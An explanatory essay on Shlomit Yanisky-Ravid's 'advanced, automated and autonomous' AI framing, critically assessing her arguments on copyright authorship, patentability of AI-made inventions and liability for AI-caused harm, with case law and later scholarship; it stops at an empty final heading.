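# Shlomit Yanisky-Ravid's "3A era": advanced, automated and autonomous AI in intellectual property and liability law

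## What is the "3A era", and which legal rules does it call into question?

The "3A era" is law professor Shlomit Yanisky-Ravid's name for the present period, in which she says AI systems are advanced, automated and autonomous. She set out the idea in articles published in 2017 and 2018, two of them with co-authors. She claims that such systems now produce paintings, music, news stories and inventions without a human performing the creative act. Copyright and patent law assume a human creator, and liability law usually assumes a human wrongdoer. If she is right, courts and agencies that apply these rules to AI will find no such person or will choose the wrong one, and legislators will have to change the rules.

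When the articles appeared, Yanisky-Ravid taught at Ono Academic College's law school in Israel and was a visiting professor at Fordham Law School in New York. She was also a fellow of Yale Law School's Information Society Project, and had been since 2011, according to the University of Lausanne biography *Professor Shlomit Yanisky-Ravid*.

### The articles and the phrase

In *Generating Rembrandt*, published in the Michigan State Law Review, Yanisky-Ravid (2017) asked who should own the works that AI systems generate, and who should be held responsible when those systems infringe rights or cause damage. The Trademark Reporter reprinted the article in its *Artificial Intelligence Issue* at the end of 2024, when text and image generators were already in wide use. It appeared alongside new pieces on the false legal citations of language models and on copyright in AI-generated images. The reprint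 keeps the original page numbers and describes the law as of 2017.

In *Copyrightability of Artworks Produced by Creative Robots and Originality* (Minnesota Journal of Law, Science & Technology), Yanisky-Ravid and Velez-Hernandez (2018) asked the narrower question of whether a robot's picture can be "original" in the sense that copyright requires. In a 2018 Cardozo Law Review article, Yanisky-Ravid and Xiaoqiong (Jackie) Liu asked whether inventions that AI systems produce should receive patents at all.

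The wording of "3A" varies slightly. *Generating Rembrandt* has "automated, autonomous, and advanced technology". The Minnesota article puts "advanced" first and applies the three words to "digital tools", while the patent article uses the same order as the Minnesota article and applies them to "AI systems". The order doesn't affect the argument. "Autonomous" matters most to the argument, and it is the word that *Generating Rembrandt* defines. Under that definition, a device is autonomous when it can carry out "a high-level task" without outside intervention. "Advanced" gets its meaning mainly from a contrast with expert systems, older programs that follow rules a person has written and that Yanisky-Ravid regards as tools. She gives no starting date for the era but asserts that it has already begun.

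### The rules that assume a human

Under the US Copyright Act, copyright initially belongs to the author, and the Supreme Court held in *Community for Creative Non-Violence v. Reid* (1989) that the author is, as a general rule, whoever actually creates the work. The statute is less clear about whether the author must be human, as *Generating Rembrandt* concedes. The US Copyright Office stated the human authorship requirement most firmly in its manual of practice, the Compendium, which lacks the force of law. Yanisky-Ravid and Velez-Hernandez quote the manual's examples of things the Office will not register: a linoleum floor with a random pebble pattern made by a mechanical process, and a piece of driftwood, even if someone has polished and mounted it.

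In *Urantia Foundation v. Maaherra* (1997), a federal appeals court considered the copyright in a holy book that its followers attributed to celestial beings. The court remarked that the Copyright Act does not expressly require a human author, but it still required some human creativity, which it found in the compiling of the revelations into one volume. Yanisky-Ravid infers that the output of a fully autonomous system would probably fail this test unless a person altered or compiled it.

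Originality is a separate requirement for copyright. In *Feist Publications v. Rural Telephone Service* (1991), the Supreme Court held that a work must originate with its author and show "at least some minimal degree of creativity". It refused copyright to a telephone directory because an obvious arrangement of names and numbers showed no creativity. The requirement is easy to meet. Forty years earlier, another federal court had thought that a copyist's bad eyesight, or a start at a clap of thunder, could produce enough variation for protection.

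The Next Rembrandt, the 2016 project behind the title of *Generating Rembrandt*, used software to analyse about 350 paintings and produce a new portrait in Rembrandt's style. The portrait copies no particular picture, so it probably passes the first half of the *Feist* test. The second half requires creativity, which *Generating Rembrandt* interprets in two ways. The Court may only have wanted to keep bare compilations of fact out of copyright, in which case the portrait passes again. Or creativity may mean an aesthetic sense peculiar to living creatures, in which case no machine can have it. Yanisky-Ravid leaves the choice open. The co-authored article adds that neither the US statute nor the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, defines originality. It also points out that a test based on finding the author's mind or personality in the work cannot be applied to a robot,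 which has neither.

Patent law raises the problem earlier than copyright does, because a patent applicant must name an inventor, the person who conceived the invention. Copyright arises automatically once someone fixes a work in a tangible form. *Artificial intelligence is breaking patent law* (2022), a short piece in Nature, states, "The patent system assumes that inventors are human". Others share Yanisky-Ravid's worry. Dornis writes in *Artificial Intelligence & Innovation* that AI can already "invent" materials, machines, manufacturing processes and drugs, and that the end of patent law is near.

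Yanisky-Ravid argues largely against the answers lawmakers gave to earlier questions about computers and authorship. In the 1970s the US Congress set up the National Commission on New Technological Uses of Copyrighted Works (CONTU) to advise it on whether new technology called for new copyright law. CONTU's 1978 report called the computer "an inert instrument" that works only when a human activates it, directly or indirectly. On that view, a computer affects the copyright in a work no more than a camera or typewriter does, and its user is the author if they contribute enough. *Generating Rembrandt* accepts this for expert systems but rejects it for neural networks, which learn from examples and can produce results their programmers did not foresee.

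Britain took a different approach in section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, which treats whoever made the "arrangements necessary" for creating a computer-generated literary, dramatic, musical or artistic work as its author. Yanisky-Ravid describes this provision in two ways that are hard to reconcile. In one passage she gives it as an example of the old habit of looking for the person behind the machine. In a later one she credits Britain with having declared human authorship irrelevant to whether a work can have copyright. Both descriptions are partly right, because the section lets a work qualify without a human creator and then assigns it to a human anyway. This complicates the argument that existing law cannot cope, because a legislature had already found a way to name an owner without finding a creator, though "arrangements necessary" leaves unclear whether the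 owner is the programmer, the user or the firm that paid.

### The argument, step by step

All three articles share a chain of reasoning, which runs as follows.

1. AI systems have certain features, among them autonomy, unpredictability and the capacity to learn. This is a factual claim about the technology.
2. Because of those features, the systems create works and inventions independently. This too is mostly factual, although "create" and "invent" are words with legal meanings.
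3. So no human stands behind the creative act. Here fact and law mix. Who chose the data, set the goal and started the program is a matter of record. Whether any of that amounts to authorship or invention is a legal judgment.
4. So a rule that requires a human author, inventor or wrongdoer leads to nobody, or to the wrong person. This is a claim about what existing law does.
5. So the law must change. This is a claim about what the law ought to do, and it needs a view of what copyright, patents and liability are for.

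The argument depends mostly on step 3, which the articles assert with varying confidence. *Generating Rembrandt* refers to "the possibility that no human is behind the creative process", while Yanisky-Ravid and Velez-Hernandez write that "there is no human behind their creations". Part of Yanisky-Ravid's support for this step is her Multiplayer Model, which lists the people and bodies that may have a hand in an AI system: programmers, data suppliers, trainers, those who give feedback, owners, operators, buyers, and even the public and the government. She argues that none of them is the main contributor to a given output, but this does not show that no human is behind it. Copyright law has a rule for works with several creators, under which joint authors own the work together. Yanisky-Ravid raises the practical objection that working out the shares of a team like the one behind The Next Rembrandt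 would be extremely difficult.

Her argument is strongest against giving the programmer rights in the output. She imagines that Z plays a melody on a piano that A designed, B manufactured and C owns. None of A, B and C owns the melody, and likewise writing software does not by itself give anyone rights in what it later produces. This seems right about the programmer. But the piano has a player, so the comparison doesn't help us decide whether the person who uses an AI system has rights in its output, unless we have already decided that the system is the player.

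The Minnesota article's discussion of a lawsuit has a similar gap. In July 2017 the technology company Rearden sued Disney over *Beauty and the Beast* and other films. It alleged that the animated face of the Beast, which Disney had made with a system called MOVA, was a derivative work and so belonged to MOVA's owner. Yanisky-Ravid and Velez-Hernandez doubt this, because owning a technology is different from owning its output. But they accept that another person whose input affected the result, for example by exposing the robot to new data, may hold the copyright. If choosing the data can be enough, step 3 fails for many works that the articles treat as the machine's own.

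Step 5 does not follow automatically from step 4 either. When a work has no author, copyright law already provides that nobody owns it and anyone may use it. *Generating Rembrandt* acknowledges that refusing copyright to the works of advanced AI is compatible in theory with the existing framework and would probably need only clarification from the courts. To conclude that legislators must act, Yanisky-Ravid needs a further reason why an ownerless work is a problem. The three articles do not all give the same reason, which is partly why their proposals differ. In *Generating Rembrandt*, the reason is accountability.

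### Why ownership comes with liability

*Generating Rembrandt* uses property theory to connect the ownership of paintings with liability for damage. Yanisky-Ravid follows the legal scholars Hanoch Dagan and Michael Heller, citing their article *The Liberal Commons* (2001) for the view that property is more than a right to exclude others. On this view, owners are also responsible for using what they own with regard for others. *Generating Rembrandt* extends the idea to intellectual property, so that whoever benefits from an AI system's output is also responsible for the harm it does. Identifying an owner therefore gives an injured party someone to sue.

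The need for such a person comes from the same premise as the authorship problem. If a system can paint with no human painter, it can also infringe or counterfeit with "no human to blame". Yanisky-Ravid borrows this point from Rebecca Crootof's work on autonomous weapons, which can select targets in ways that no individual intended. She also draws on Yale law professor Jack Balkin, who in 2015 described the difficulty as how to distribute rights and responsibilities among people when a non-human agent produces a benefit or a harm. She calls the result the accountability gap, in which an AI system causes harm or infringes a right and existing rules hold no one responsible.

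Failing to find a wrongdoer is more serious than failing to find an author, because it leaves someone with an uncompensated loss, while a picture without an author is free for the public to use. The liability problem is therefore the better reason for changing the law, but it is less clear that assigning ownership would solve it. Strict liability, which makes people pay for harm even when they were not at fault, can apply to people who own nothing that the system made. *Generating Rembrandt* recognises that accountability need not follow ownership in such schemes, and rejects strict liability for individuals as unjust and inefficient where the system is autonomous and unpredictable. Yet its own proposal would make users accountable for systems that it assumes they cannot predict.

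Yanisky-Ravid also wants to extend the link beyond copyright to tort and criminal law, including accidents involving driverless cars, because AI systems are software and copyright protects software. This is the weakest step in the article's argument, since copyright in a car's code governs who may copy the code and has little bearing on who should compensate an injured pedestrian.

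## What does the framing say AI systems can do, and is it right?

Each of the three articles describes the technology with a list of features, ten in each copyright article and eight in the patent article. The lists overlap heavily, and most of the differences come from splitting or merging items.

| What the feature concerns | *Generating Rembrandt* | Minnesota article | Patent article |
|---|---|---|---|
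| The output | creative; unpredictable and new | innovative; unpredictable | creative; unpredictable |
| Control over the work | autonomous and independent; "free choice"; goal oriented | autonomous; independent; free choice; goal oriented | independent and autonomous; free choice |
| Learning and data | collects outside data; learns; evolves | evolves and learns | evolves; collects outside data |
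| Performance | rational; efficient | rational; efficient; accurate | rational; efficient and accurate |

The performance features matter least to the case for machine authorship, since a pocket calculator is efficient and accurate but nobody considers it an author. The case depends on five other features: creativity, autonomy, unpredictability, evolution through learning, and "free choice".

### What the five words mean

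*Generating Rembrandt* calls a system "creative" if it can produce entirely new works instead of copying existing ones. Software can do this, but so can a machine that scatters pebbles at random. In ordinary speech, creativity also implies some understanding of what one is making. Late in the article, Yanisky-Ravid says that even if a machine could produce a unique picture of a subject, she thinks it "very unlikely" that it would understand what the subject is.

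Yanisky-Ravid defines "autonomous" as carrying out a high-level task without outside intervention. This describes what happens between the start of a task and its result, but not who chose the task. She immediately loosens the definition to "minimum human intervention", and a trade-press article she cites there describes the AI of the time as solving narrow problems with "minimal – though not zero" human intelligence.

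"Unpredictable" means that the results surprise the people who wrote the software. Yanisky-Ravid attributes this partly to random input. But randomness in a program stays within limits that someone has set. A genetic algorithm, for instance, makes random changes to candidate solutions, keeps the ones that score best, and repeats, but somebody has to decide what may vary and what counts as a good score. Straus (2021), in *Will Artificial Intelligence Change some Patent Law Paradigms?*, cites the legal scholar Daria Kim for the point that such a program does nothing "out of the blue", because the search needs preconditions that determine how it runs.

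The claim that AI systems are "constantly evolving" is true during training. After that, a typical system doesn't change between outputs unless someone trains it again.

"Free choice" is the most inflated of the five terms, and Yanisky-Ravid herself puts it in quotation marks. She defines it as the ability to choose between alternatives in order to reach the best outcome. A satnav does this when it compares routes and shows the quickest, and so does an old-fashioned chess program. Elsewhere in the article she goes much further and credits AI systems with "an independent choice of what to create and how to create it". Her definition covers only the choice of how to create something, and even that requires some measure of what is best. Terms like "free choice" encourage the "Eliza effect" she warns about in a footnote, which is people's tendency to see human traits in responsive programs.

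### Expert systems and neural networks

Much of the argument depends on the contrast between expert systems and neural networks. An expert system applies rules and facts that people have written into a "knowledge base". For example, a medical program might have a rule that two particular symptoms together suggest a particular disease. Yanisky-Ravid calls expert systems "quasi-AI" because they can use only the knowledge people have entered.

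A neural network consists of many simple units. Each one multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes on a signal:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights, b is an adjustable offset and f is a fixed function. A training program, rather than a person, sets the weights. In the most common method, it repeatedly compares the network's output with a target and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The finished network can therefore respond to patterns that its programmers never noticed and can't identify by inspecting the weights. Yanisky-Ravid is right that this distinguishes such a network from an expert system.

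People still supply the examples, the target, the measure of error and the decision to stop. Straus's outline of the process begins with obtaining good data and cleaning it, for instance by removing outliers, before any training. Yanisky-Ravid begins her own account of learning by trial and error with the words "Given a goal", but does not say who gives it.

She also expects the next generation of AI to be capable of "unsupervised learning", which she says uses random methods "in unexpected and dangerous ways". The term is less alarming than it sounds, because it means that the training examples come without the right answers attached (Goold 2021, *Artificial Authors*). Unsupervised learning was also already in use in 2017. Yanisky-Ravid cites a New York exhibition that year whose pictures came from a pair of competing networks, and she describes the technique as unsupervised learning.

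### From "could not predict" to "did not create"

The claim that no human stands behind the creative act rests mainly on unpredictability. Yanisky-Ravid reasons that programmers create the system but cannot predict its works, and that "consequently" the system's creativity does not result from theirs. She adds a weaker claim, that the causal link is too loose to justify giving programmers ownership.

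The stronger version doesn't follow, because knowing a result in advance is different from bringing it about. An astronomer predicts an eclipse without causing it, and a potter makes a bowl without knowing exactly how the glaze will run. Predictability also depends on the level of detail. Yanisky-Ravid and Velez-Hernandez imagine a portrait whose subject the operators do not know until the robot has generated it, but the operators would presumably still have expected a portrait.

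The weaker version is more plausible. Someone who writes a general-purpose network and never sees the data others train it on has contributed little to any particular picture. But like the piano comparison, this argument counts only against the programmer.

Dan Burk, a law professor at the University of California, Irvine, rejects the inference altogether and names the patent article among the writings he thinks exaggerate. Legal scholars often use the word "emergent" for results that nobody programmed or expected. Burk (2021), in *AI Patents and the Self-Assembling Machine*, replies that emergence is "by no means an indicator of autonomous creation", since chemists and biologists have dealt with it for decades.

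His main example is the hybridoma, a cell made by fusing an antibody-producing cell with a cancer cell. The fused cell gets endless growth from the cancer cell and one particular antibody from the other, so it produces that antibody indefinitely. Nobody can foresee whether a given fusion will work or which antibody it will yield, so researchers make hundreds of fusions and look for a useful one. US patent law treats the invention as conceived when a person recognises what has appeared, and no one has proposed naming the cell as the inventor.

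Burk thinks the same rule fits machine learning. People choose what these systems look for, set the statistical limits and decide which of the many outputs are interesting enough to keep. He adds that the systems do not train themselves or switch themselves on. He compares their users to the farmer in *Bowman v. Monsanto* (2013), who argued that patented soybeans had copied themselves. The Supreme Court held the farmer responsible because he had planted and tended the soybeans.

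The hybridoma example shows that surprise alone proves nothing about who invented something. It is a less convincing guide to how much the human contributes, because a hybridoma doesn't test its own antibodies and report the best one. Software can generate candidates, score them and discard the failures, which leaves the person with less to recognise. Switching a system on is also weak evidence of authorship, since a patron who commissions a portrait starts the process but the painter paints it.

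### The two main examples

Researchers at the University of Konstanz in Germany built e-David, a robot arm with five brushes and a camera. After the arm paints some strokes, the camera photographs the canvas, and software compares the photograph with the target image to choose the next strokes. Yanisky-Ravid opens *Generating Rembrandt* with this robot, presenting it as an artist that silently judges its own brushwork and makes "autonomous and unpredictable decisions about the image it is creating". She also stresses that it can take new photographs and paint from them, which she counts as the robot's own creative input.

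Her footnote to the passage gives a plainer account. The software picks colours and strokes, and it corrects for inaccurate brushwork and for paint that mixes unpredictably. So some of the unpredictability comes from the paint.

Later in the article, Yanisky-Ravid stops treating e-David as an autonomous artist. In discussing expert systems, she cites the Konstanz project to support the point that many art-making machines have discretion only within what people have programmed. In the part on US copyright law, she writes that the works of current systems "like e-David" probably qualify for copyright, because human trainers give feedback or someone programs a desired goal. A few pages later, she classes e-David as "quasi-AI", whose makers must program all its "creative" faculties directly, and contrasts it with a "hypothetical" system that learns, such as a neural network. The article's title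 says the human-like authors "are already here", but by this later account its opening example is not one, and the system that would be one is hypothetical.

AARON, a drawing program she cites as one of the more sophisticated systems, has the same problem. It followed rules that the painter Harold Cohen wrote by hand.

The Next Rembrandt is a better example, because its software did extract patterns from data. Motoarca (2024, Yale Journal of Law & Technology) attributes the project to the bank ING and the advertising agency J. Walter Thompson in Amsterdam. Yanisky-Ravid and Velez-Hernandez list Microsoft, Delft University of Technology and two Dutch museums among the partners. The team first studied the proportions of the faces in Rembrandt's work. A face-recognition algorithm then classified the geometric patterns he typically used, and the software generated new features from them. The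 team also collected more than 150 gigabytes of digitally rendered graphics, in addition to the roughly 350 paintings, to reproduce the texture and layers of real paint.

So people chose the painter, the data and the aim of passing for a genuine Rembrandt. No one drew the face, and the team may well not have known what it would look like. But if a programmed goal is enough to connect e-David's pictures to humans, it should be enough to connect this portrait to them too, regardless of who ought to own it. The same test would connect the output of nearly every neural network to humans, since training a network normally requires a goal.

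### Who chose what in four later works

Patrick Goold, a legal scholar at City, University of London, questioned people who make such works. He looked for one novel, one play, one picture and one set of musical compositions, all made with machine learning between January 2015 and January 2020, and each using different technology. He interviewed three of the creators for about an hour each, speaking to one member where the creator was a group. The fourth answered written questions.

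The novel, *1 the Road*, comes closest to what Yanisky-Ravid describes. Ross Goodwin connected a laptop to a camera, a microphone, a clock and a GPS unit, mounted the equipment on a Cadillac and drove from Brooklyn to New Orleans. A neural network turned the data into prose, and nobody edited the text. Goodwin had spent a year training the network on about twenty million words of poetry, science fiction and "bleak" writing. He left out Jack Kerouac, whose *On the Road* the book imitates, as "too on the nose". He also planned the route, including a stop at a supposedly haunted house to see what the network would write there.

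Roslyn Helper wrote her play, *The Lifestyle of the Richard and Family*, with SwiftKey, a phone keyboard that learns a user's habits and suggests three options for the next word. She typed the first letter of a line, chose among the suggestions word by word, and later cut the material down to give it a narrative. For the portrait *Edmond de Belamy*, the French collective Obvious gathered 20,000 portraits and selected 14,000 of them by hand. Its members adjusted and retrained the network until they liked the results, generated hundreds of images and picked a few. Taryn Southern made the backing music for her album *I AM AI* with Amper, a pre-trained program in which the user sets features such as genre, mood and instruments. She sent the program's suggestions back for changes until she was happy with each song.

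Goold sorts these decisions into choices about inputs, training and outputs. He thinks all four works are very likely original enough for copyright in the United States, the European Union and Britain. This counts against the view that such works have no human author, especially since the press had presented several of them as the first of their kind made by a machine.

Four works can't settle the general question, and Goold doesn't claim they do. He expects some machine-learning works to fail the originality test. He found his subjects through Google, and most already considered their work art, so the sample leaves out people who generate text or pictures with little thought. His evidence also comes mainly from the creators' own accounts, and they have an interest in making their contribution sound large.

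*1 the Road* also suggests the best reply available to Yanisky-Ravid. The book opens with "It was nine seventeen in the morning, and the house was heavy." The time came from a clock and the rest from the network. Goodwin decided what kind of book it would be and what would feed into it, but neither he nor anyone else chose those words. Copyright protects the expression of an idea, not the idea itself. Yanisky-Ravid could therefore accept that humans made every choice Goold records and still argue that most of those choices belong to the idea, while the machine produced the expression. Goold recognizes this difficulty and answers that the exact route and the selection of sensors probably count as expression, but he admits that the question would be new for a US court.

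I think the reply works fairly well for Goodwin's novel and badly for Helper's play, where a person approved every word.

### Carrying out a task and choosing it

AI systems have become far more capable since these works appeared. AI agents now carry out work in many steps, such as writing and testing software, with nobody directing each step. That is surely a "high-level" task, so an agent that finishes one meets Yanisky-Ravid's definition of autonomy, even though somebody assigned it the task.

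Burk compares AI systems to screwdrivers and power drills. The comparison fits badly if a system is given a mathematical conjecture and returns a proof that nobody had thought of. A mathematician who proves someone else's conjecture gets the credit for the proof. By the same reasoning, choosing the problem wouldn't make humans the source of the solution. If people then simplified or strengthened the proof, the published version would be partly their work.

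AI systems can now carry out tasks autonomously, and Yanisky-Ravid described this ability before her own examples could support it. "An independent choice of what to create" would require them to choose their own projects, which is a different ability. Her authorship argument may not depend on that, since a painter who works on commission is still an author. It does depend on the human contributing little, and how much the human contributes varies from work to work, even with the same system. Someone who types a single line and accepts the first result has chosen the task and little else, while someone who spends weeks directing and revising may have shaped most of the work.

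## What legal changes did the articles draw from it?

The three articles all start from the premise that AI systems create without a human creator, but they propose different remedies. Yanisky-Ravid and Velez-Hernandez would let robots be authors and hold copyright. *Generating Rembrandt* would make the system's user the owner of what it produces and answerable for it. The patent article would allow no patents on machine-made inventions. The first two remedies conflict because they give ownership of a machine-made picture to different parties. The third concerns patents, but its reasoning also counts against giving anyone copyright in such a picture.

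### Judging the work instead of the maker

Yanisky-Ravid and Velez-Hernandez prefer an objective test of originality, based only on the finished work, to a subjective test based on what the artist thought and intended. An objective test works for robots too and spares courts from guessing at a human artist's hidden intentions. They propose that an average observer compare the new work with earlier ones and decide whether it is recognisably different. They borrow this observer from infringement law, where courts ask whether two works are substantially similar.

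Yanisky-Ravid and Velez-Hernandez take *Schrock v. Learning Curve* (2009) as a guide to how different a work must be from its source to have its own copyright. The court asked only for enough variation to tell the new work from the old one. The same court had set a stricter test in *Gracen v. Bradford Exchange* (1983), where a painter had based a picture of Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* on a still from the film. Judge Richard Posner wrote that such a work must be "substantially different" from its source. He worried that if two people each made a close copy of the Mona Lisa, a court could hardly tell whether the second had copied the first or the original painting.

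They also discuss Cecilia Giménez, who tried to restore a 120-year-old fresco in a church in Borja, Spain. Her "botched" version became famous and appeared on T-shirts and postcards. They ask what would follow if she had been a robot. Under an objective test, whether she was a robot wouldn't matter, because anyone can see that the new picture differs from the old one, whatever the restorer intended. The Next Rembrandt would also pass the test, since it copies no particular painting.

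This settles whether the picture qualifies for copyright but not who owns it. Yanisky-Ravid and Velez-Hernandez call the objective test a necessary step towards recognising robots as legal entities that can hold copyright, as firms do. But a firm has people who can license its works and defend it in court, and it has assets to pay damages. The software behind The Next Rembrandt has neither, so the law would also have to appoint someone to act for it and provide money for damages. *Generating Rembrandt* raises part of this objection itself, noting that a computer cannot sue over copying or transfer its rights to someone who could.

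If the comparison were the only test, it would also change the law for human artists. US copyright law requires only that the author didn't copy the work from someone else and showed a little creativity, so two people who independently paint the same picture can each have copyright in their own version. An observer who only compares pictures would reject the later one. That would bring copyright closer to patent law's novelty requirement, which Congress expressly declined to add to copyright in 1976. The comparison might also allow copyright in the linoleum floor that the Copyright Office refuses to register, if its random pebbles made a visibly new pattern.

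### Ruling out the machine and the people behind it

Yanisky-Ravid considers two arguments for letting an AI system own its works. One is that the system resembles a person in its intelligence and perhaps its consciousness. The other is that the law already treats companies as legal persons and can even convict them of crimes. She rejects both, largely on practical grounds. A machine cannot sue, has no lifespan from which to count the usual copyright term, and needs no reward for working. Her main worry is that people would lose control. Even if AI systems one day qualify for rights and duties, she thinks it would be better to assign these to their users.

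She then uses the Multiplayer Model to rule out the humans who contribute to the system. She argues that the system's autonomy and unpredictability separate all of them from the output, and that their number dilutes each contribution. She calls data and feedback suppliers "crucial to the process" but excludes them "because they are not authors". This assumes what she needs to show, since the dispute is about whether choosing the data or picking the best result can amount to authorship. She excludes the remaining candidate, the programmer, with the piano comparison.

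The number of contributors is a weaker reason than it looks. A film may have hundreds of contributors and still have an owner under copyright law, often through the work-made-for-hire rule. Yanisky-Ravid's solution is based on the same rule.

### The work-made-for-hire rule

Section 201 of the US Copyright Act treats the employer, or whoever else the work was prepared for, as the author of a work made for hire. That party owns the copyright unless a signed agreement says otherwise. Section 101 provides two ways for a work to qualify:

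- An employee makes it within the scope of their employment.
- Someone specially commissions it, both parties sign an agreement calling it a work made for hire, and it belongs to one of nine categories. These are contributions to collective works, parts of films or other audiovisual works, translations, supplementary works, compilations, instructional texts, tests, answer material for tests, and atlases.

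In *Community for Creative Non-Violence v. Reid*, the outcome depended on which of these applied. A charity for homeless people had commissioned a statue from James Earl Reid, and each side claimed the copyright. The Supreme Court used the general law of agency, which governs when one person acts for another, to decide who counts as an employee. It considered how far the hiring party controlled the work, whether that party could assign further tasks, and whether it provided the tools and employee benefits. Reid was a skilled sculptor working in his own studio with his own tools, so he was an independent contractor. Sculpture is also not one of the nine categories, so the statue was not a work made for hire.

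In the AI work-made-for-hire model, the system takes the place of the employee or contractor and the user takes the place of the employer. The rule's fixed term suits a machine well because it does not depend on when the author died. Copyright in a work made for hire lasts 95 years from publication or 120 years from creation, whichever ends first.

The user is harder to identify. Yanisky-Ravid says it will often be whoever tells the system what to paint or write, but it may also be whoever takes the financial risk of buying or hiring the machine. These can be different people, as when a freelance illustrator directs a system that a studio has paid for.

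She names the bank ING as the likely owner of The Next Rembrandt, as long as "certain legal requirements were met". She suggests in a footnote that the portrait might count as a compilation or a contribution to a collective work, which seems a stretch for a single painting. Under the model, ING would also be liable if the portrait infringed someone's rights.

Existing law might reach the same result. If the team's choices amount to authorship, ING could acquire the copyright through employment and written contracts. A firm that reproduces an infringing picture can be liable even if it doesn't own the picture and didn't know about the infringement. The model therefore mainly changes who owns a work, and does so only when no human has contributed enough to be an author.

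### Objections to the model

Yanisky-Ravid concedes that the model needs new legislation, because the present work-made-for-hire rule is narrow and its nine categories leave out most of what AI systems produce. She proposes adding the model as the "tenth missing category". She also concedes that a system might create something outside the scope of its supposed employment, and that countries such as France leave copyright with the employee. More fundamentally, the law would first have to accept that a work can have copyright without a human creator. The work-made-for-hire rule can't establish that by itself, and a US appeals court later refused to let it do so in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025).

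Yanisky-Ravid's most damaging concession is that it may not make sense to create a new legal framework just to encourage users of creative AI systems. A record company has to find musicians, promote them, run a studio and pay sound engineers, so it has a claim to the copyright that rewards its investment. The user of a creative AI system "needs only buy the machine and supply it with materials". She replies that her model is broader than the existing rule, but this doesn't answer the point about cost.

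The choice of the user is also awkward, because she has already ruled out the operator. She defines the operator as the person who activates the system, and later says that the user is often the one who "operates and provides directions to the machine". An employer need not have created anything, so the user could be the employer without being an author. This is only a partial defence, because she had ruled the operator out as a bearer of responsibility too, and the same argument would allow the law to treat the programmer's firm as the employer. The case for the user rests on a policy judgment that whoever chooses to run a system and profits from it is best placed to control it. That is a reasonable ground for responsibility, whether or not the system is an author.

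The argument about incentives has a similar problem. Yanisky-Ravid writes that machines obviously need no incentive to work, and that copyright in their output would restrict the public for no benefit. Near the end of the article, she says that the goals of copyright law support leaving such works unprotected, but in the next sentence she concludes that the law should be amended to protect them.

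The best way to reconcile these positions is to treat copyright as something the user receives in exchange for accepting responsibility. But the people most likely to cause harm may not want the copyright. Someone who generates a counterfeit for quick sale has little use for 95 years of exclusive rights, and the victim needs a remedy whether or not the counterfeiter owns the copyright.

### No patents on machine-made inventions

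In the patent article, Yanisky-Ravid and Liu argue that inventions made by AI systems should not be patentable at all, and that businesses can rely instead on being first to market, licence agreements and electronic controls. They present this as better than a rival proposal to grant patents but tighten the non-obviousness requirement, the test of whether an invention would have been obvious to a skilled person in the field.

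A Hebrew position paper from Ono Academic College, *חוות דעת בנושא אמצאות תוצרת בינה מלאכותית* ("Opinion on inventions made by artificial intelligence"), summarises more of their reasons. They argue that the race to register first may reduce output, that patents last equally long for simple and complex inventions, and that the inventions would have appeared without protection. They add that patent law is poorly suited to inventions with many contributors, and that infringement suits are difficult because a court can't always trace an infringement to a human.

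Suppose a company asks an AI system for a stronger coat hook, and the system produces an unfamiliar shape that holds twice the weight. Without a patent, the company can still be the first to sell the hook, but a rival can buy one, measure it and make copies. A licence binds only those who agree to it, and electronic controls can't protect moulded plastic. These alternatives to a patent work better for software that runs on the company's own servers, or for a manufacturing process that outsiders never see.

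These alternatives to patents work there because the company can keep the invention secret, which is a serious drawback. A patent gives its owner up to twenty years of exclusive rights in return for publishing how the invention works. The patent article maintains that its alternatives would still promote disclosure, but the Ono position paper warns that refusing patents would push companies towards trade secrets. It also warns of false reporting, because if a hook invented by a machine can't be patented and one invented by a person can, the company has a strong incentive to name an engineer as the inventor.

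The proposal is stronger where inventing has become inexpensive. A company that can generate ten thousand hook designs in an afternoon needs little incentive to do so, and patents on all of them would obstruct other hook makers. But manufacturing and testing may remain expensive. A drug that an AI system designs in a day still needs clinical trials, and a company may not pay for them if competitors can copy the drug.

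There is a case for treating patents and copyright differently. A patent can stop someone who reaches the same invention independently, while copyright stops only copying, so large numbers of machine-made patents would burden the public more than large numbers of copyrighted machine-made pictures. But Yanisky-Ravid's own reasons for her two positions are hard to reconcile. Her argument that the absence of an owner creates an accountability gap would also apply to unpatented inventions, and her argument that inventions would appear without legal protection would also apply to pictures.

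### Who pays for harm?

Yanisky-Ravid grants that tort law, which compensates people for injuries, and criminal law have different justifications from copyright, but she thinks the work-made-for-hire model would still be useful in both. In criminal law the model would achieve little by itself, because most serious crimes require a guilty state of mind, which a person doesn't acquire by owning a system's output.

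In tort law, Yanisky-Ravid argues that strict liability isn't enough because AI systems are autonomous and unpredictable. In 2014, the law professor David Vladeck had proposed strict liability "completely uncoupled from notions of fault" for some accidents involving driverless cars. He expected these cars to be much safer than the ones they replaced, so he did not base his proposal on their being unusually dangerous.

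Those features seem to support Vladeck. By Yanisky-Ravid's own account, the law often uses strict liability when fault or causation would be too complicated to prove, and unpredictable machines make both harder to prove. Her model also amounts to strict liability if users must pay even when they took every reasonable care, but if they pay only when they were careless, it leaves the accountability gap for the unforeseeable harms that worried her.

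The comparison with an independent contractor makes this worse. In general, US employers are liable for harm that their employees wrongfully cause in the course of their work. People who hire independent contractors usually are not, apart from exceptions such as especially dangerous work. If a shop's delivery robot knocks someone down, the victim can sue the shop if the law treats the robot as an employee. But if the law treats it as a contractor, the shop may not be liable, and the victim is left with a claim against a robot that has no money.

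*Generating Rembrandt* treats employees and independent contractors as nearly interchangeable, but says that a system acting autonomously "can be compared to an independent contractor". So the more autonomous the system, the less the analogy helps the victim. Calling every system an employee would avoid this problem, but employment depends heavily on control, and the article's premise is that people don't control what these systems do. A statute could make users liable without the analogy.

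Jack Balkin's work points towards that simpler solution. He argues that people wrongly imagine a little person inside the robot, with good or bad intentions, and that laws about robots should bind the humans and organisations that use them. According to Yanisky-Ravid, he proposes that operators owe duties of good faith and fair dealing to their customers and end-users. Other businesses would owe duties to the general public, including a duty not to push the costs of their activities onto it.

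She cites Balkin in support of her model, and he also wants people to be answerable. But describing the system as a creative employee comes close to the "little person" he warns against. The two proposals may also hold different people responsible. If someone types a request into a company's image generator, Balkin's rules would protect that person from the company, while the work-made-for-hire model could make the same person the "employer" who has to answer for the image.

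### Later proposals on patents

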